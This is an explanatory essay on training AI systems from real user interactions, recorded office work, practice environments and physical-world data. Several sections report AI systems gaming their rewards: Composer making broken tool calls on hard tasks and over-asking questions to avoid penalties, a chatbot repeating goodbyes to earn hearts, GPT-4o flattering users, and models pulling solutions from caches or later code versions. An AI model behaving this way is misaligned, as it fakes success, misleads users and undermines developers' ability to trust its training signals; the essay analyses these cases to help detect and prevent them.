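Composer is a coding agent that carries out a programmer's requests. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so Cursor also trains Composer on real sessions.

Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Software in the editor records how users respond, and the company's systems turn those responses into rewards and adjust the weights. The engineers then run the new version on a set of tests, including the company's own benchmark, CursorBench, to check whether the update has made the model worse in unexpected ways. If the results are good, they release it. The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day and keep the data almost entirely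 on-policy.

In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. These figures also come from the company, which gave no sample sizes or margins of error. Whether an edit stays in the code is a better measure than a keypress because it reflects what the programmer did afterwards, although an edit can also stay because nobody looked at it again.

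### Reward hacking in live products

Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way its designers did not intend, without doing the task better. Composer did this in two ways. The first involved invalid tool calls, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained one, so those examples could never earn a negative reward, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If success earned +1 and failure −1 (invented figures), a serious attempt at a task with a 30% chance of success would earn 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a broken call would earn 0. Training therefore replaced serious attempts at hard tasks with broken calls more often. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

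Composer also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty by writing no code. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. Cursor's staff saw in their monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit a flaw anywhere from the logging software to the reward calculation. But they argue that the hacking is less likely to go unnoticed. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users trying to get work done will object, and each objection helps developers find the flaw.

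This argument holds if users dislike the trick and the reward reflects their dislike. Cursor caught the evasive questions by monitoring the rate of edits, and its engineers have also used monitoring to catch cheating in simulations. For example, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model that was supposed to rewrite a deleted function but recovered part of it from a leftover cache file.

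An experiment at Meta provides stronger evidence against relying on users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a chatbot to earn more heart emojis. Users had attached hearts to about 0.1% of its messages, so the researchers trained a separate model on a million examples to predict which responses would receive one. They used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The heart reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in different versions of the chatbot.

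In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the highest weight on the new reward received 28% more hearts than the version without it, or about 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100. But its helpfulness score fell by about 16%, and the share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely to receive one, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes several times in a row while the user was still typing. With a weight of 0.1, hearts rose by 9.7% and helpfulness fell by about 4%, and the researchers did not see the repeated goodbyes.

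The researchers found the reward hacking by reading conversations and counting words. Users' reactions did not reveal it in this case, since the version that hacked the reward most visibly also received the most hearts.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation.

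The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and did not estimate how much of the problem the ratings caused.

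Changing the weights of the rewards can reverse the result. In an example with invented scores, a user asks about a weak business plan. The main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the reward based on ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If the two rewards have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65, and the model learns to flatter even though the individual scores are the same.

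OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' response. It completed the release on Friday, 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems even when live tests look good.

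Wider use did reveal the problem within days, which partly supports Cursor's argument. But the signals OpenAI had trained on and tested with had favored the flawed behavior. Programmers may also be better able to catch such a failure than people who want personal advice. They can run the code to see whether it works, whereas someone who gets bad advice about a quarrel may never find out.

### Feedback inside one firm

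Most organisations have far less feedback than Cursor or Meta. NVIDIA's internal assistant, NVInfo AI, answers employees' questions about things such as benefits, policies and the cafeteria menu. It serves over 30,000 people, but only about 800 used it in a typical week, asking around 2,000 questions. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) reports that users gave it 1,224 ratings in three months, 495 of them negative. At 2,000 questions a week, this is roughly one rating for every 21 questions and one negative rating for every 53.

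A thumbs-down also does not show what went wrong. The assistant sends each question to one of seven specialised components, rewrites it, searches for documents, ranks them and composes an answer, and any of these steps can fail. When someone asked how many vacation days employees in Canada get, the assistant sent the question to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. When asked about the "RESS" (Real Estate & Site Services) planning team, it expanded the abbreviation to "Resource Planning" and found nothing.

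Shukla and colleagues attributed 26 of the 495 failures (5.25%) to sending a question to the wrong component and estimated that bad rewriting caused another 3.2%. The remaining 91.5% had causes that the project did not set out to fix. The analysis was slow. An AI judge flagged 140 questions as misdirected, but only 32 were (the paper counts these errors differently in different places). People had to review 250 failures by hand to find ten bad rewrites.

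To fix the first problem, the team fine-tuned a smaller model to choose the component. They combined 729 existing examples with the 32 corrected ones, removed duplicates, and trained on 60% of the remaining 685. The small model had 8 billion weights and the model it replaced had 70 billion. Both chose correctly 96% of the time, but the small one took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26. Overall accuracy did not improve, although the new version handled the question about Canada correctly.

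For the rewriting problem, the team selected four of the ten failures and had a larger model generate 5,000 similar examples. After fine-tuning on most of these, a small model rewrote 77.5% of questions correctly, compared with 73.8% for the large model it replaced. But the team tested both models on other examples from the same artificial set, so the result may not hold for employees' real questions.

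The limited feedback helped the team find two faults and speed up parts of the system, but it was not enough to train on directly. Collecting more was hard because company policy restricted the storage of complete questions and answers, and the team had to remove personal information from what it kept.

### Learning from chat users' replies

Few users press a rating button, but many reply, and a reply such as "I asked for a table" gives feedback unintentionally. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback on the model's previous answer, and most of it was negative. Users rephrased their request, asked for missing information, or pointed out an error, sometimes with a correction.

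The requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic on average than random ones. When the researchers read them, they found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused. If developers rewarded answers just because users praised them, they would encourage the model to comply with such requests.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints could help with training. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, either with or without seeing the complaint, and fine-tuned two small models on the answers. The results depended on the test. With WildChat data, the small model Vicuna-7b scored 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, when GPT-4o-mini had seen the complaints, and 6.38 when it hadn't. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, the corresponding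 scores were 23.4 and 28.0. Vicuna had scored 26.0 on WildBench before fine-tuning, so training on the answers written with the complaints lowered its score. The researchers suggest that training a model to infer unspoken wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, obtained better results with a different method. They also used WildChat conversations, but they did not need a stronger model to write new answers. Instead, they compared the probabilities that the model assigns to each token of an answer before and after it sees the user's next message. The training signal for token i is

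Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ]

where x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message, yᵢ is the token, and y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the answer before it. In one of their examples, the user wants a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, and the model answers yes but adds an explanation. The user then repeats that the answer should be only one word. With that message in view, the model gives the extra words a lower probability. If the probability of one of them falls from 0.6 to 0.1 (invented figures), its signal is log(0.1/0.6) ≈ −1.8, and training makes the word less likely the next time. This is a policy gradient in which each token has its own reward, so the method also identifies which part of the answer caused the complaint.

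After training on 14,000 conversations, Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares answers. It also improved from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions, and slightly on general knowledge. Three other models also improved on the first two tests, but the smallest, Qwen3-4B, fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The data was off-policy because its answers came from older OpenAI models, and the gains might be larger for a company that trained on its own model's conversations. The two studies used different tests, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

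Both approaches assume that users' replies carry information about what they want. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which uses a person's past conversations to adjust answers without changing the model's weights, formally assumes that, on average, the answer after a message containing feedback satisfies the user more than the answer before it. This can fail in individual cases if the model misunderstands the complaint, the user has moved on to the next part of the task, or the user's goal has changed. Even when the assumption holds, the more satisfying answer may be less accurate. If a user wrongly insists that a correct answer is mistaken, a model trained to satisfy that user will learn to give way, which is the behaviour OpenAI had to withdraw.

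### Outcomes that nobody sees

Other data is missing because of decisions that people or models have already made. Statisticians call labels selective when outcomes are recorded only for cases that an earlier decision let through. For example, a lender can't observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans, and a model trained without those outcomes can be badly wrong.

Suppose 200 people with low incomes apply for a loan. The loan officer phones their employers and approves the 50 who have secure jobs, but doesn't record the calls. Two of the 50 (4%) default. Of the 150 rejected applicants, 30 (20%) would have defaulted, but the lender never finds out. A model trained on the lender's records will predict that people with low incomes default 4% of the time. If the lender then lets the model approve all such applicants without the phone calls, 32 of the next 200 (16%)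 will default. Training on more records of the same kind would make the model more confident in its prediction without correcting the error.

Coding assistants have the same problem with the suggestions they withhold. Jackson and colleagues describe a filter in GitHub Copilot, a rival product, that the programmer Parth Thakkar examined in 2022. The filter calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed no suggestion. Cursor's engineers guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. If they are right and the score was too low for some rare programming language, users of that language would see few suggestions, so their acceptances could provide little evidence of the error.

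As with loans, developers can fill the gap by letting some of these cases through at random. Policy gradient training does this to a degree, because the model chooses its actions partly at random and sometimes shows a suggestion it usually withholds. If it shows one in every 100, a developer can count each observed response 100 times when estimating how users would respond to all of them. With over 400 million requests a day, testing a withheld suggestion in one in 10,000 requests would produce 40,000 labels a day, and each test would distract a programmer only for a moment.

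### Labels from people who do not check

An acceptance is also a poor label if the user did not read what they accepted. Consider Tab's simplified reward rule when a suggestion contains an error that users always reject if they check it and always accept if they don't. If users check a share c of suggestions, the chance of acceptance is 1 − c, and the expected reward for showing the faulty suggestion is (1 − c) − 0.25 = 0.75 − c, which is positive whenever users check less than 75% of suggestions. If they check half, the model receives an average reward of +0.25 for showing the error, and training makes that error more likely.

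A correct suggestion earns 0.75 under the same assumptions, so the difference in reward between a correct suggestion and a faulty one is c. This difference is 1 when users check everything and 0 when they check nothing, in which case no number of acceptances will teach the model to avoid errors.

Users notice obvious mistakes more easily than subtle ones, so training on what they accept should remove the obvious mistakes first. Users may also check less as the model improves, which would make the labels less reliable just as the remaining errors become harder to find. Developers can partly compensate by using later evidence, such as whether a colleague rejects the code in review or it causes a fault a month later. They can also pay experts to inspect a random sample of accepted work. If the experts find errors in 18 of 200 accepted suggestions, about 9% of the positive labels are wrong, and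 developers can stop treating acceptance as proof of quality.

### Tasks that last hours or days

All of these methods work best when people respond often. Jackson and colleagues reported that Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but they expected future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. Cursor was already testing longer tasks in January 2026, when it described experiments with coding agents that ran for weeks. Its later product, Projects, keeps track of work over months and delegates tasks to thousands of subordinate agents, according to *Cursor lance Projects en version bêta*.

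A programmer who judges an edit every ten minutes gives 48 judgments in an eight-hour day, while a programmer who assigns a single day-long task gives only one. Jackson and colleagues expect judgments of longer tasks to be clearer, since the user evaluates a complete result instead of a fragment. But if a new version of the model came out every five hours, about 14 versions would come out during a three-day task, so the data would no longer be on-policy.

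It also becomes harder to trace a result to the action that caused it. A long attempt can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, and Cursor found that one bad tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, its engineers therefore added short hints at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools when the model had tried to use one that did not exist. With the hint, the model gives the wrong tool a lower probability, and the engineers then train the model without the hint to match those probabilities at that step. This resembles the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, except that the hint replaces the user's complaint. It works well for a missing tool because the computer reports the error immediately. But if an agent chooses a poor database design and the program becomes slow days later, someone has to trace the slowdown to that choice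 before adding a hint.

People are also more likely to accept work without checking it closely when the task is long. A programmer can read a three-line suggestion in seconds, but may only skim a day's work from an agent and run the tests before accepting it. People will probably hand over whole days of work only where they already trust the agent, so developers will get few labels for the long tasks on which it is weakest.

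## Recording office work and building practice environments

Cursor can learn from programmers' responses because programmers already use its product. Many insurers and finance departments don't yet use AI to settle claims or prepare budgets, so nobody there is accepting or rejecting a model's suggestions. A developer who wants data on such work can record people at their computers, pay professionals for demonstrations or past work, or build a simulated office where a model can practise.

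### Recording screens and keystrokes

Recording software saves screenshots along with each click and keystroke. Suppose an employee files a taxi receipt. She opens the expenses program, clicks on the category menu, chooses "Travel", types 34.50 and presses Enter. These steps make five fine-tuning examples, and a model trained to imitate enough such examples learns how people operate menus and forms.

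A recording of an office worker doesn't include her goal. Developers can ask her to write it down before she starts, which interrupts her, or use a model to guess it from the recording. They also have to work out where each task begins and ends, since people switch to their email halfway through. And the recording doesn't show whether she did the task correctly. If she chose the wrong category, an accountant may correct it three weeks later on another computer, and a model trained on the recording would learn the mistake.

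### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Meta began recording its own staff in April 2026. Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*, which draws on memos that Reuters saw, describes software called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). It logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on the work computers of US employees and contingent workers, and took periodic screenshots for context. It ran on an approved list of programs and websites, such as Gmail, Google Chat and the code editor VS Code. Meta's stated reason was that its models were still poor at choosing from dropdown menus, using keyboard shortcuts and moving between windows.

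The software covered more than 200 programs and websites, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*, which also relies on Reuters. It could capture emails, chat messages, browsing history, copied text and changes to code. A model doesn't need all of this data to learn how a dropdown menu works, but to train one to approve invoices, the recording has to include the invoice as well as the click on "Approve". The content that makes a recording useful is therefore often what staff want to keep private.

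In *Meta Gives Workers Pause Button on Controversial Tracking Tool*, Turner reports that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg gave employees another reason for recording staff. He told them in May that models learn from watching very smart people, and that Meta's staff were on average significantly more intelligent than the people it could hire through contractors. He also said that no humans were reviewing the data and that Meta removed content as far as possible.

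Employees could not refuse at first. They feared the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some complained that it drained their batteries and used up their home internet allowance, and others thought they were training their own replacements. Meta has cut about 8,000 jobs this year, roughly 10% of its workforce. More than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against the software by June, and the total later passed 1,800.

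In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Some could also apply for a full exemption, including people who handle sensitive material and remote workers with bandwidth or charging problems. The petitioners called this "insufficient and unsatisfactory", according to Mint's *‘Eye of Sauron’, ‘super uncomfortable’*, and demanded that Meta scrap the programme. If people paused the software whenever they dealt with a dismissal or a legal dispute, the data would include plenty of routine work but almost no sensitive work, however long Meta kept recording.

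Later that month, a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could access the collected data. TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026) reports that the data included private conversations, transcriptions and performance information. At the launch, Meta had said that managers would have no access, according to Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents*, and its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, had called the data "tightly controlled". Meta switched the software off within hours and said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly.

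MCI was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta has not cancelled it, but says participation would be optional if it returned. It is unclear whether the recordings improved any model. A manager said in July that Meta had not used them to train its latest models, according to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, which cites Business Insider. The same month, Bosworth said the data had been more useful than expected. Both statements could be true if Meta used the data only in experiments, but Meta has not reconciled them.

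### Paying professionals

A professional who agrees to demonstrate a task knows what the developer is recording and can work on an invented case, without exposing a client's secrets. The developer can also choose the case. For example, if the former bankers in OpenAI's Project Mercury had modelled many healthy companies but few near bankruptcy, OpenAI could commission more models of companies near bankruptcy and keep a record of every step, including the errors the bankers find and correct.

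Past work is more realistic because it had to satisfy an actual client. But the finished product omits most of the steps that produced it, and the person who made it may have no right to sell it. Removing the names may not be enough to protect the client, since a financial model of a takeover, for example, can reveal how much the buyer was prepared to pay.

Developers can also try to buy a whole company's records. According to Dagens PS's *Saurons öga*, Google agreed to pay $10 million for data from the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, but former cabin crew temporarily blocked the sale. Staff may object to such a sale even after their employer has stopped operating.

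AI companies once relied on contractors who earned a few dollars an hour for simple labelling. *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025) argues that models can now do the basics, and that improving them requires specialists who work full-time for months on data for long, complicated tasks. In interviews for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain heard that experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage. One difficulty is making sure contractors don't use a language model to do the work, since the developer would then be paying for data that only reproduces what models can already do.

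Demonstrations are useful where good examples are easy to get but a reliable automatic score is not. Each one shows a single way of doing the task, and a banker who doesn't make the model's typical mistakes won't show how to recover from them. In a hypothetical case, a demonstration that takes ten hours at $100 an hour costs the developer $1,000. A practice task can cost about the same to build, and a model can attempt it thousands of times.

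### How developers build and score an environment

Barber and Denain spoke to or corresponded with 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that build practice environments. One environment can support hundreds of tasks. Each task has its own instruction and a grader, usually a program, that scores the result. A copy of Excel, for example, could be used for tasks involving budgets, sales reports and payroll.

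Suppose a developer wants a model to summarise sales by region. The developer builds a copy of a spreadsheet program, fills a sheet with 4,000 fictional sales, and includes 60 refunds that the model has to subtract. The grader compares the model's totals with the correct ones. A model could pass by typing in the totals without building a working table, so the grader also changes one sale and checks whether the total updates. Another person solves the task without seeing the answer, to confirm that it is possible.

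Such precautions against reward hacking were the interviewees' top priority. Models have looked up solutions online, and in coding tasks they have opened later versions of the code that already contained the fix. Builders usually need many rounds of testing to find these loopholes. For work with no single correct result, such as a set of slides, a language model can score the result against a list of criteria, but the model in training may then learn to raise its score without improving the work.

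Tasks also need the right difficulty. In GRPO, a common RL method, the model attempts the same task many times, and the training signal for each attempt depends on the difference between its reward and the group's average. If all 64 attempts in a group fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. If one attempt succeeds with a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the average is 1/64, so the difference is about +0.98 for the success and −0.02 for each failure.

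If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of n attempts contains at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time has about a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, but only a 6% chance if it succeeds 0.1% of the time. For this reason, several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%. When the model succeeds about 70% of the time, a developer might replace the task with a harder one.

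Poor copies of software are another problem. One researcher complained that people use AI to quickly generate buggy websites that are useless for training. If a copy's "Save" button works only on the second click, for example, a model may learn to click every "Save" button twice. The companies that make the original software know its quirks best, which makes them natural partners for AI developers.

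### What environments cost

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees cited a price of $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. Individual tasks mostly cost $200 to $2,000, and exclusive rights raise the price four- or fivefold. If a $300,000 copy supports 300 tasks that cost $1,000 each to write, the total is $600,000, or $2,000 per task.

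Training on a task also costs money. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that the model makes 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. At that rate, training on the task costs $480 per run, or $2,400 over five runs.

Adding this to the purchase price makes cheap tasks less attractive. A $200 task costs $2,600 in total and a $2,000 task costs $4,400. If every expensive task is useful, the cheap ones are better value only when more than 59% of them are useful (2,600 / 4,400). But the result depends heavily on the price of computing. At a tenth of Mechanize's figure, the totals would be $440 and $2,240, and cheap tasks would be better value if 20% of them were useful. Mechanize builds environments, so it benefits if developers accept its figure.

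Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) puts the computing cost of training on one hard programming task at roughly $10 to $1,000. It notes that a developer could buy a million environments at $1,000 each for $1 billion. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than that on environments within a year. For comparison, they put OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing for research and development at about $19 billion.

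### Would better environments speed up progress?

Besiroglu and colleagues, who founded Mechanize, believe that good environments are the bottleneck. They note that AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from games of Go, used more computing power in training than the language model GPT-3 but could only play Go. GPT-3 could write essays and code because it had learned from text on many subjects. They expect current RL to produce models that solve hard puzzles but struggle with work that is difficult to check. An environment for training a model to practice law, for example, would have to assess whether the model could build a persuasive case and win in court.

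The comparison shows that a model needs broad data, but it is weaker evidence for building environments by hand. GPT-3 got its breadth from text that people had written for other reasons, whereas an environment builder has to create each new kind of work deliberately.

Redwood Research agrees that better environments matter but doubts that they will speed up progress beyond its existing trend. It argues that developers were already improving their environments in 2024 and 2025, so the trend includes the effect of those improvements, and progress would slow without further ones. Redwood would expect a jump if developers had so far gained little from good environments and such environments were a much better investment than the alternatives, but it saw no public evidence of this.

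Models might also start building environments for themselves. In 2025, Redwood guessed that this would require at least 80% reliability on tasks that take a person 24 hours. It expected a gradual effect, because models can help human builders long before they can replace them.

The interviews support the idea that environments limit progress, but also give reason to expect gradual improvement. Builders said quality control was the hardest part of expansion, and a large budget cannot immediately produce people who can supervise hundreds of task writers. For the same reason, much higher spending on computing than on environments does not prove that environments are unimportant. A more direct test would train the same model with the same amount of computing on older and newer environments and compare the results on unfamiliar office work.

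### A log for an insurance claims team

An insurer could collect more useful data than Meta while recording much less, by logging decisions instead of keystrokes. Suppose a team of 20 handles 12,000 water damage claims a year without AI (all figures in this example are invented). The claims software saves an entry each time a handler makes a decision.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Case state | Policy terms, photographs, a $400 plumber's bill, a $2,600 repair estimate | Preserves what the handler could see |
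| Action | Approved $3,000 without sending a surveyor | Gives a model a decision to imitate or assess |
| Actor | Handler 14, or the name and version of a model | Separates human decisions from a model's |
| Reason | "Photographs match the plumber's account" | Shows which evidence mattered |
| Later outcome | Day 70: the customer reports mould behind the kitchen cupboards | Helps show whether the decision was right |

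The software has to save the case as it stood at that moment. If it saved only a link to the claim file, the link would later lead to a version that includes photographs of the mould. A model trained on that version would learn to rely on evidence that no handler has on the first day. Handlers should also enter their reasons immediately, since support staff at Airbnb gave more consistent notes during conversations than afterwards.

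The software gives every action a number so that a handler can link the mould to the original decision. When the customer calls on day 70, the handler who answers selects the action that seems to have caused the problem, here the decision not to send a surveyor. The handler could be wrong, so a senior colleague checks a sample of these links.

The insurer also has to wait before it treats a claim as successful. Suppose 10% of customers reopen their claims, spread evenly over the six months after payment. Only about 1.7% of the claims paid a month ago will have been reopened. If the insurer counted the rest as successes, the team's month-old decisions would appear to fail about one-sixth as often as those more than six months old. The insurer should label claims only after the full six months.

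A low payment should not count as a success, because a model rewarded for low payments would learn to underpay customers. Senior claims handlers could instead review a random sample of claims and decide what each customer was owed under the policy. Complaints that the insurer or an ombudsman upholds would provide further evidence.

### Personal data and test cases

Before training, the insurer replaces names and policy numbers with codes and keeps the key in a separate system so it can still add later outcomes. It can shift all dates within a claim by the same random number of days, which hides the real dates but preserves the 70-day gap. Free text and photographs are harder to clean. A picture of a damaged kitchen might show a child's face or a prescription on the fridge.

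If each claim contains 40 identifying details and the software removes 99% of them, it still misses 4,800 across 12,000 claims. People therefore have to check samples, and the insurer has to restrict access even to the cleaned data. It should test those restrictions before it starts recording, given what happened at Meta.

The insurer also sets aside 600 claims for testing and never uses them for training. All entries from one claim must go in the same set. Otherwise a model could learn about the mould from a later entry in training and then appear to predict it in the test. Some test claims should be more recent than any in the training data, since the model will have to handle future claims.

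If a model handles 85% of the 600 test claims correctly, the margin of error is about three percentage points. But if 2% of claims are fraudulent, the test contains only about 12 of them, which is too few to judge how well the model detects fraud. The insurer should add more fraudulent claims and report the model's accuracy on them separately.

### Workers' consent

A handler who fears for her job may not feel free to refuse. The insurer can reduce the pressure by ensuring that refusal has no consequences, keeping the log out of performance reviews, and letting handlers see and withdraw their entries. It should tell them that withdrawing an entry does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Before recording begins, it should also agree with staff representatives on what will happen to jobs if the model works well.

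Employees' consent may not be enough to make recording their work legal. According to Dagens PS, Sweden's privacy regulator requires employers who monitor staff to have an objective reason, keep the monitoring proportionate, and be able to show that less intrusive methods would not serve the same purpose. An insurer that logs decisions has a stronger case than one that records every keystroke, but would still have to justify each field it logs.

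Refusals can also leave gaps in the data. If four of the 20 handlers refuse and everyone does similar work, the insurer loses about a fifth of its data. But if those four handle all the suspected fraud, it loses every example of fraud work. The insurer could offer the specialists extra pay or more control over their entries, but it should not make participation compulsory just because their knowledge is rare.

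### What the log would miss

Much of a claims handler's work happens in conversation. She might approve a claim partly because the customer described the leak clearly on the phone, then write only that the photographs matched the plumber's account. The insurer could record calls, which would reduce privacy further, but it would still miss a colleague's remark at the next desk that this plumber always exaggerates.

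Some judgement is also hard to put into words. An experienced handler may sense that a stain is too old to have come from last week's leak without knowing which detail made her think so. If she has to enter a reason in the software, she may give one that sounds plausible but had little to do with her decision. The log also leaves out suspicions she considered and dismissed.

These gaps become a practical problem if the insurer turns its old claims into a practice environment. Suppose a model orders a survey on a claim where the handler approved payment without one. There is no report to give the model. The environment's builder could invent one, but it would reflect their assumptions about what surveyors find. To get real reports, the insurer could send surveyors to a random 5% of the claims it would normally approve without a visit. With 10,000 such claims a year, at $250 per visit, it would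 get 500 reports a year for $125,000.

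## Collecting data from vehicles, robots and factories

An insurer can log its claims handlers' decisions because the handlers work in software. When a worker pushes a rubber seal into a window frame, the only record may be the finished window, which doesn't show how she angled the seal, how hard she pushed or when she felt it slip into place. Developers who want robots to do such work have to create most of the records themselves.

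### Why physical work leaves little data

Cameras capture motion but not force. A video of someone plugging in a USB cable looks almost the same whether the connector is sliding in or jamming. Davison's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* describes RH20T, a dataset of over 110,000 robot recordings of about 150 tasks that includes readings of force, touch and sound. Such datasets are small compared with text datasets. In 2023, the largest datasets in robotics research held a few tens of hours. Open X-Embodiment, a project of 21 institutions, then pooled about 2,000 hours from 22 types of robot, which is less than 12 weeks of continuous recording.

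Repeating physical attempts also takes time and money, because developers can't copy a robot the way they copy a container. If a robot takes two to three minutes to pack a phone into its box, 64 attempts take two to three hours, and someone has to unpack the box each time. Using more robots shortens the wait, but each one costs money, and two robots of the same model can differ slightly in calibration.

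A robot that fails can break a phone, itself or someone's finger. Firms therefore use robots where they rarely fail, and learn little about the cases where they would. According to *The physical AI deployment gap*, an essay from the investment firm a16z, manufacturing usually requires reliability above 99.9%. At 1,000 picks a day, a robot with a 95% success rate fails 50 times, compared with once at 99.9%. A firm that rejects the 95% robot gets no deployment data to help build the more reliable one.

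Developers have five main ways to collect data on physical work.

| Method | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle fleet logs | Video, speed, steering and braking on real roads | What would have happened after a different action |
| Remote operation of robots | The robot's camera images, joint positions and commands | The speed and touch of a person working by hand |
| Cameras worn by workers | Skilled people at their normal pace, in real workplaces | Force, robot actions, and anything the hands hide |
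| Sensors already in plants | Torque, pressure, temperature and current, over years | Most manual work, and all but a few failures |
| Simulation | Unlimited attempts, with failures that cost nothing | Any physical effect the programmers left out |

### How a driving fleet finds rare events

Modern cars already carry cameras and computers, and their logs can pair each video frame with the driver's steering and braking. But a model learns almost nothing from another hour of ordinary motorway driving, so developers want recordings of rare events, such as a mattress falling off a van.

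To illustrate with invented fleet figures, suppose a rare event happens once in a million hours of driving. A developer with 100 test cars that each drive ten hours a day would wait almost three years, on average, to record one case. A fleet of 100,000 customers' cars, each driven an hour a day, would encounter one every ten days.

Uploading 100,000 hours of video a day would be impractical, so the cars send only selected clips. Each car keeps the last minute or so of video in memory and overwrites it unless a trigger fires, such as hard braking, a driver taking over from the software, or a large gap between what the model predicted and what happened next. If triggers fire once every 100 hours and each saves 20 seconds, the fleet sends 1,000 clips a day, or about 5.6 hours of video. Only one clip in 10,000 would show a falling load. Once the developer has found a few of these clips, it can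 train a small program to recognise falling loads and send it to the cars as a new trigger.

Later video frames help software label earlier ones. A white shape on the road could be a plastic bag or a fridge, but if the car in front drives over it two seconds later, software can label it as a bag in the earlier frames. The developer adds the labelled clips to the training data and tests each new version before release, as Cursor does. It can also run that version in customers' cars, where it makes decisions without touching the controls. When those decisions differ from the driver's, the developer gets new clips.

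This selection overrepresents rare events. If one training clip in ten contains debris, the model may learn to brake for shadows, so developers mix in ordinary driving or give the rare clips less weight. Triggers also miss events that nobody reacted to. A driver who narrowly passes a cyclist without noticing him doesn't brake, so the car doesn't save the clip. A small random sample of ordinary driving would catch some of these cases, just as Cursor's model can learn from suggestions it usually withholds.

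Tesla and Waymo collect different kinds of data. Tesla has sold millions of cars with cameras, and their owners mostly drive them or supervise the software, so it can draw on many roads and a great deal of human driving to imitate. Waymo has a much smaller fleet of robotaxis in selected cities, but the cars drive themselves, so the logs contain its own software's mistakes. They also carry lidar, which measures distance with laser light. When a Tesla owner takes over, the log contains a correction, but it can't show whether the car would have crashed. (Companies also use miles driven as evidence of safety, which is a separate use from training.)

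### Plant sensors and simulation

Some factories already record force. An electric screwdriver on an assembly line may save the torque and angle for every screw, and the torque rises too early when a screw goes in crooked. If the plant stores each reading under the product's serial number, it can label the reading with the outcome of the final inspection and any later warranty claim.

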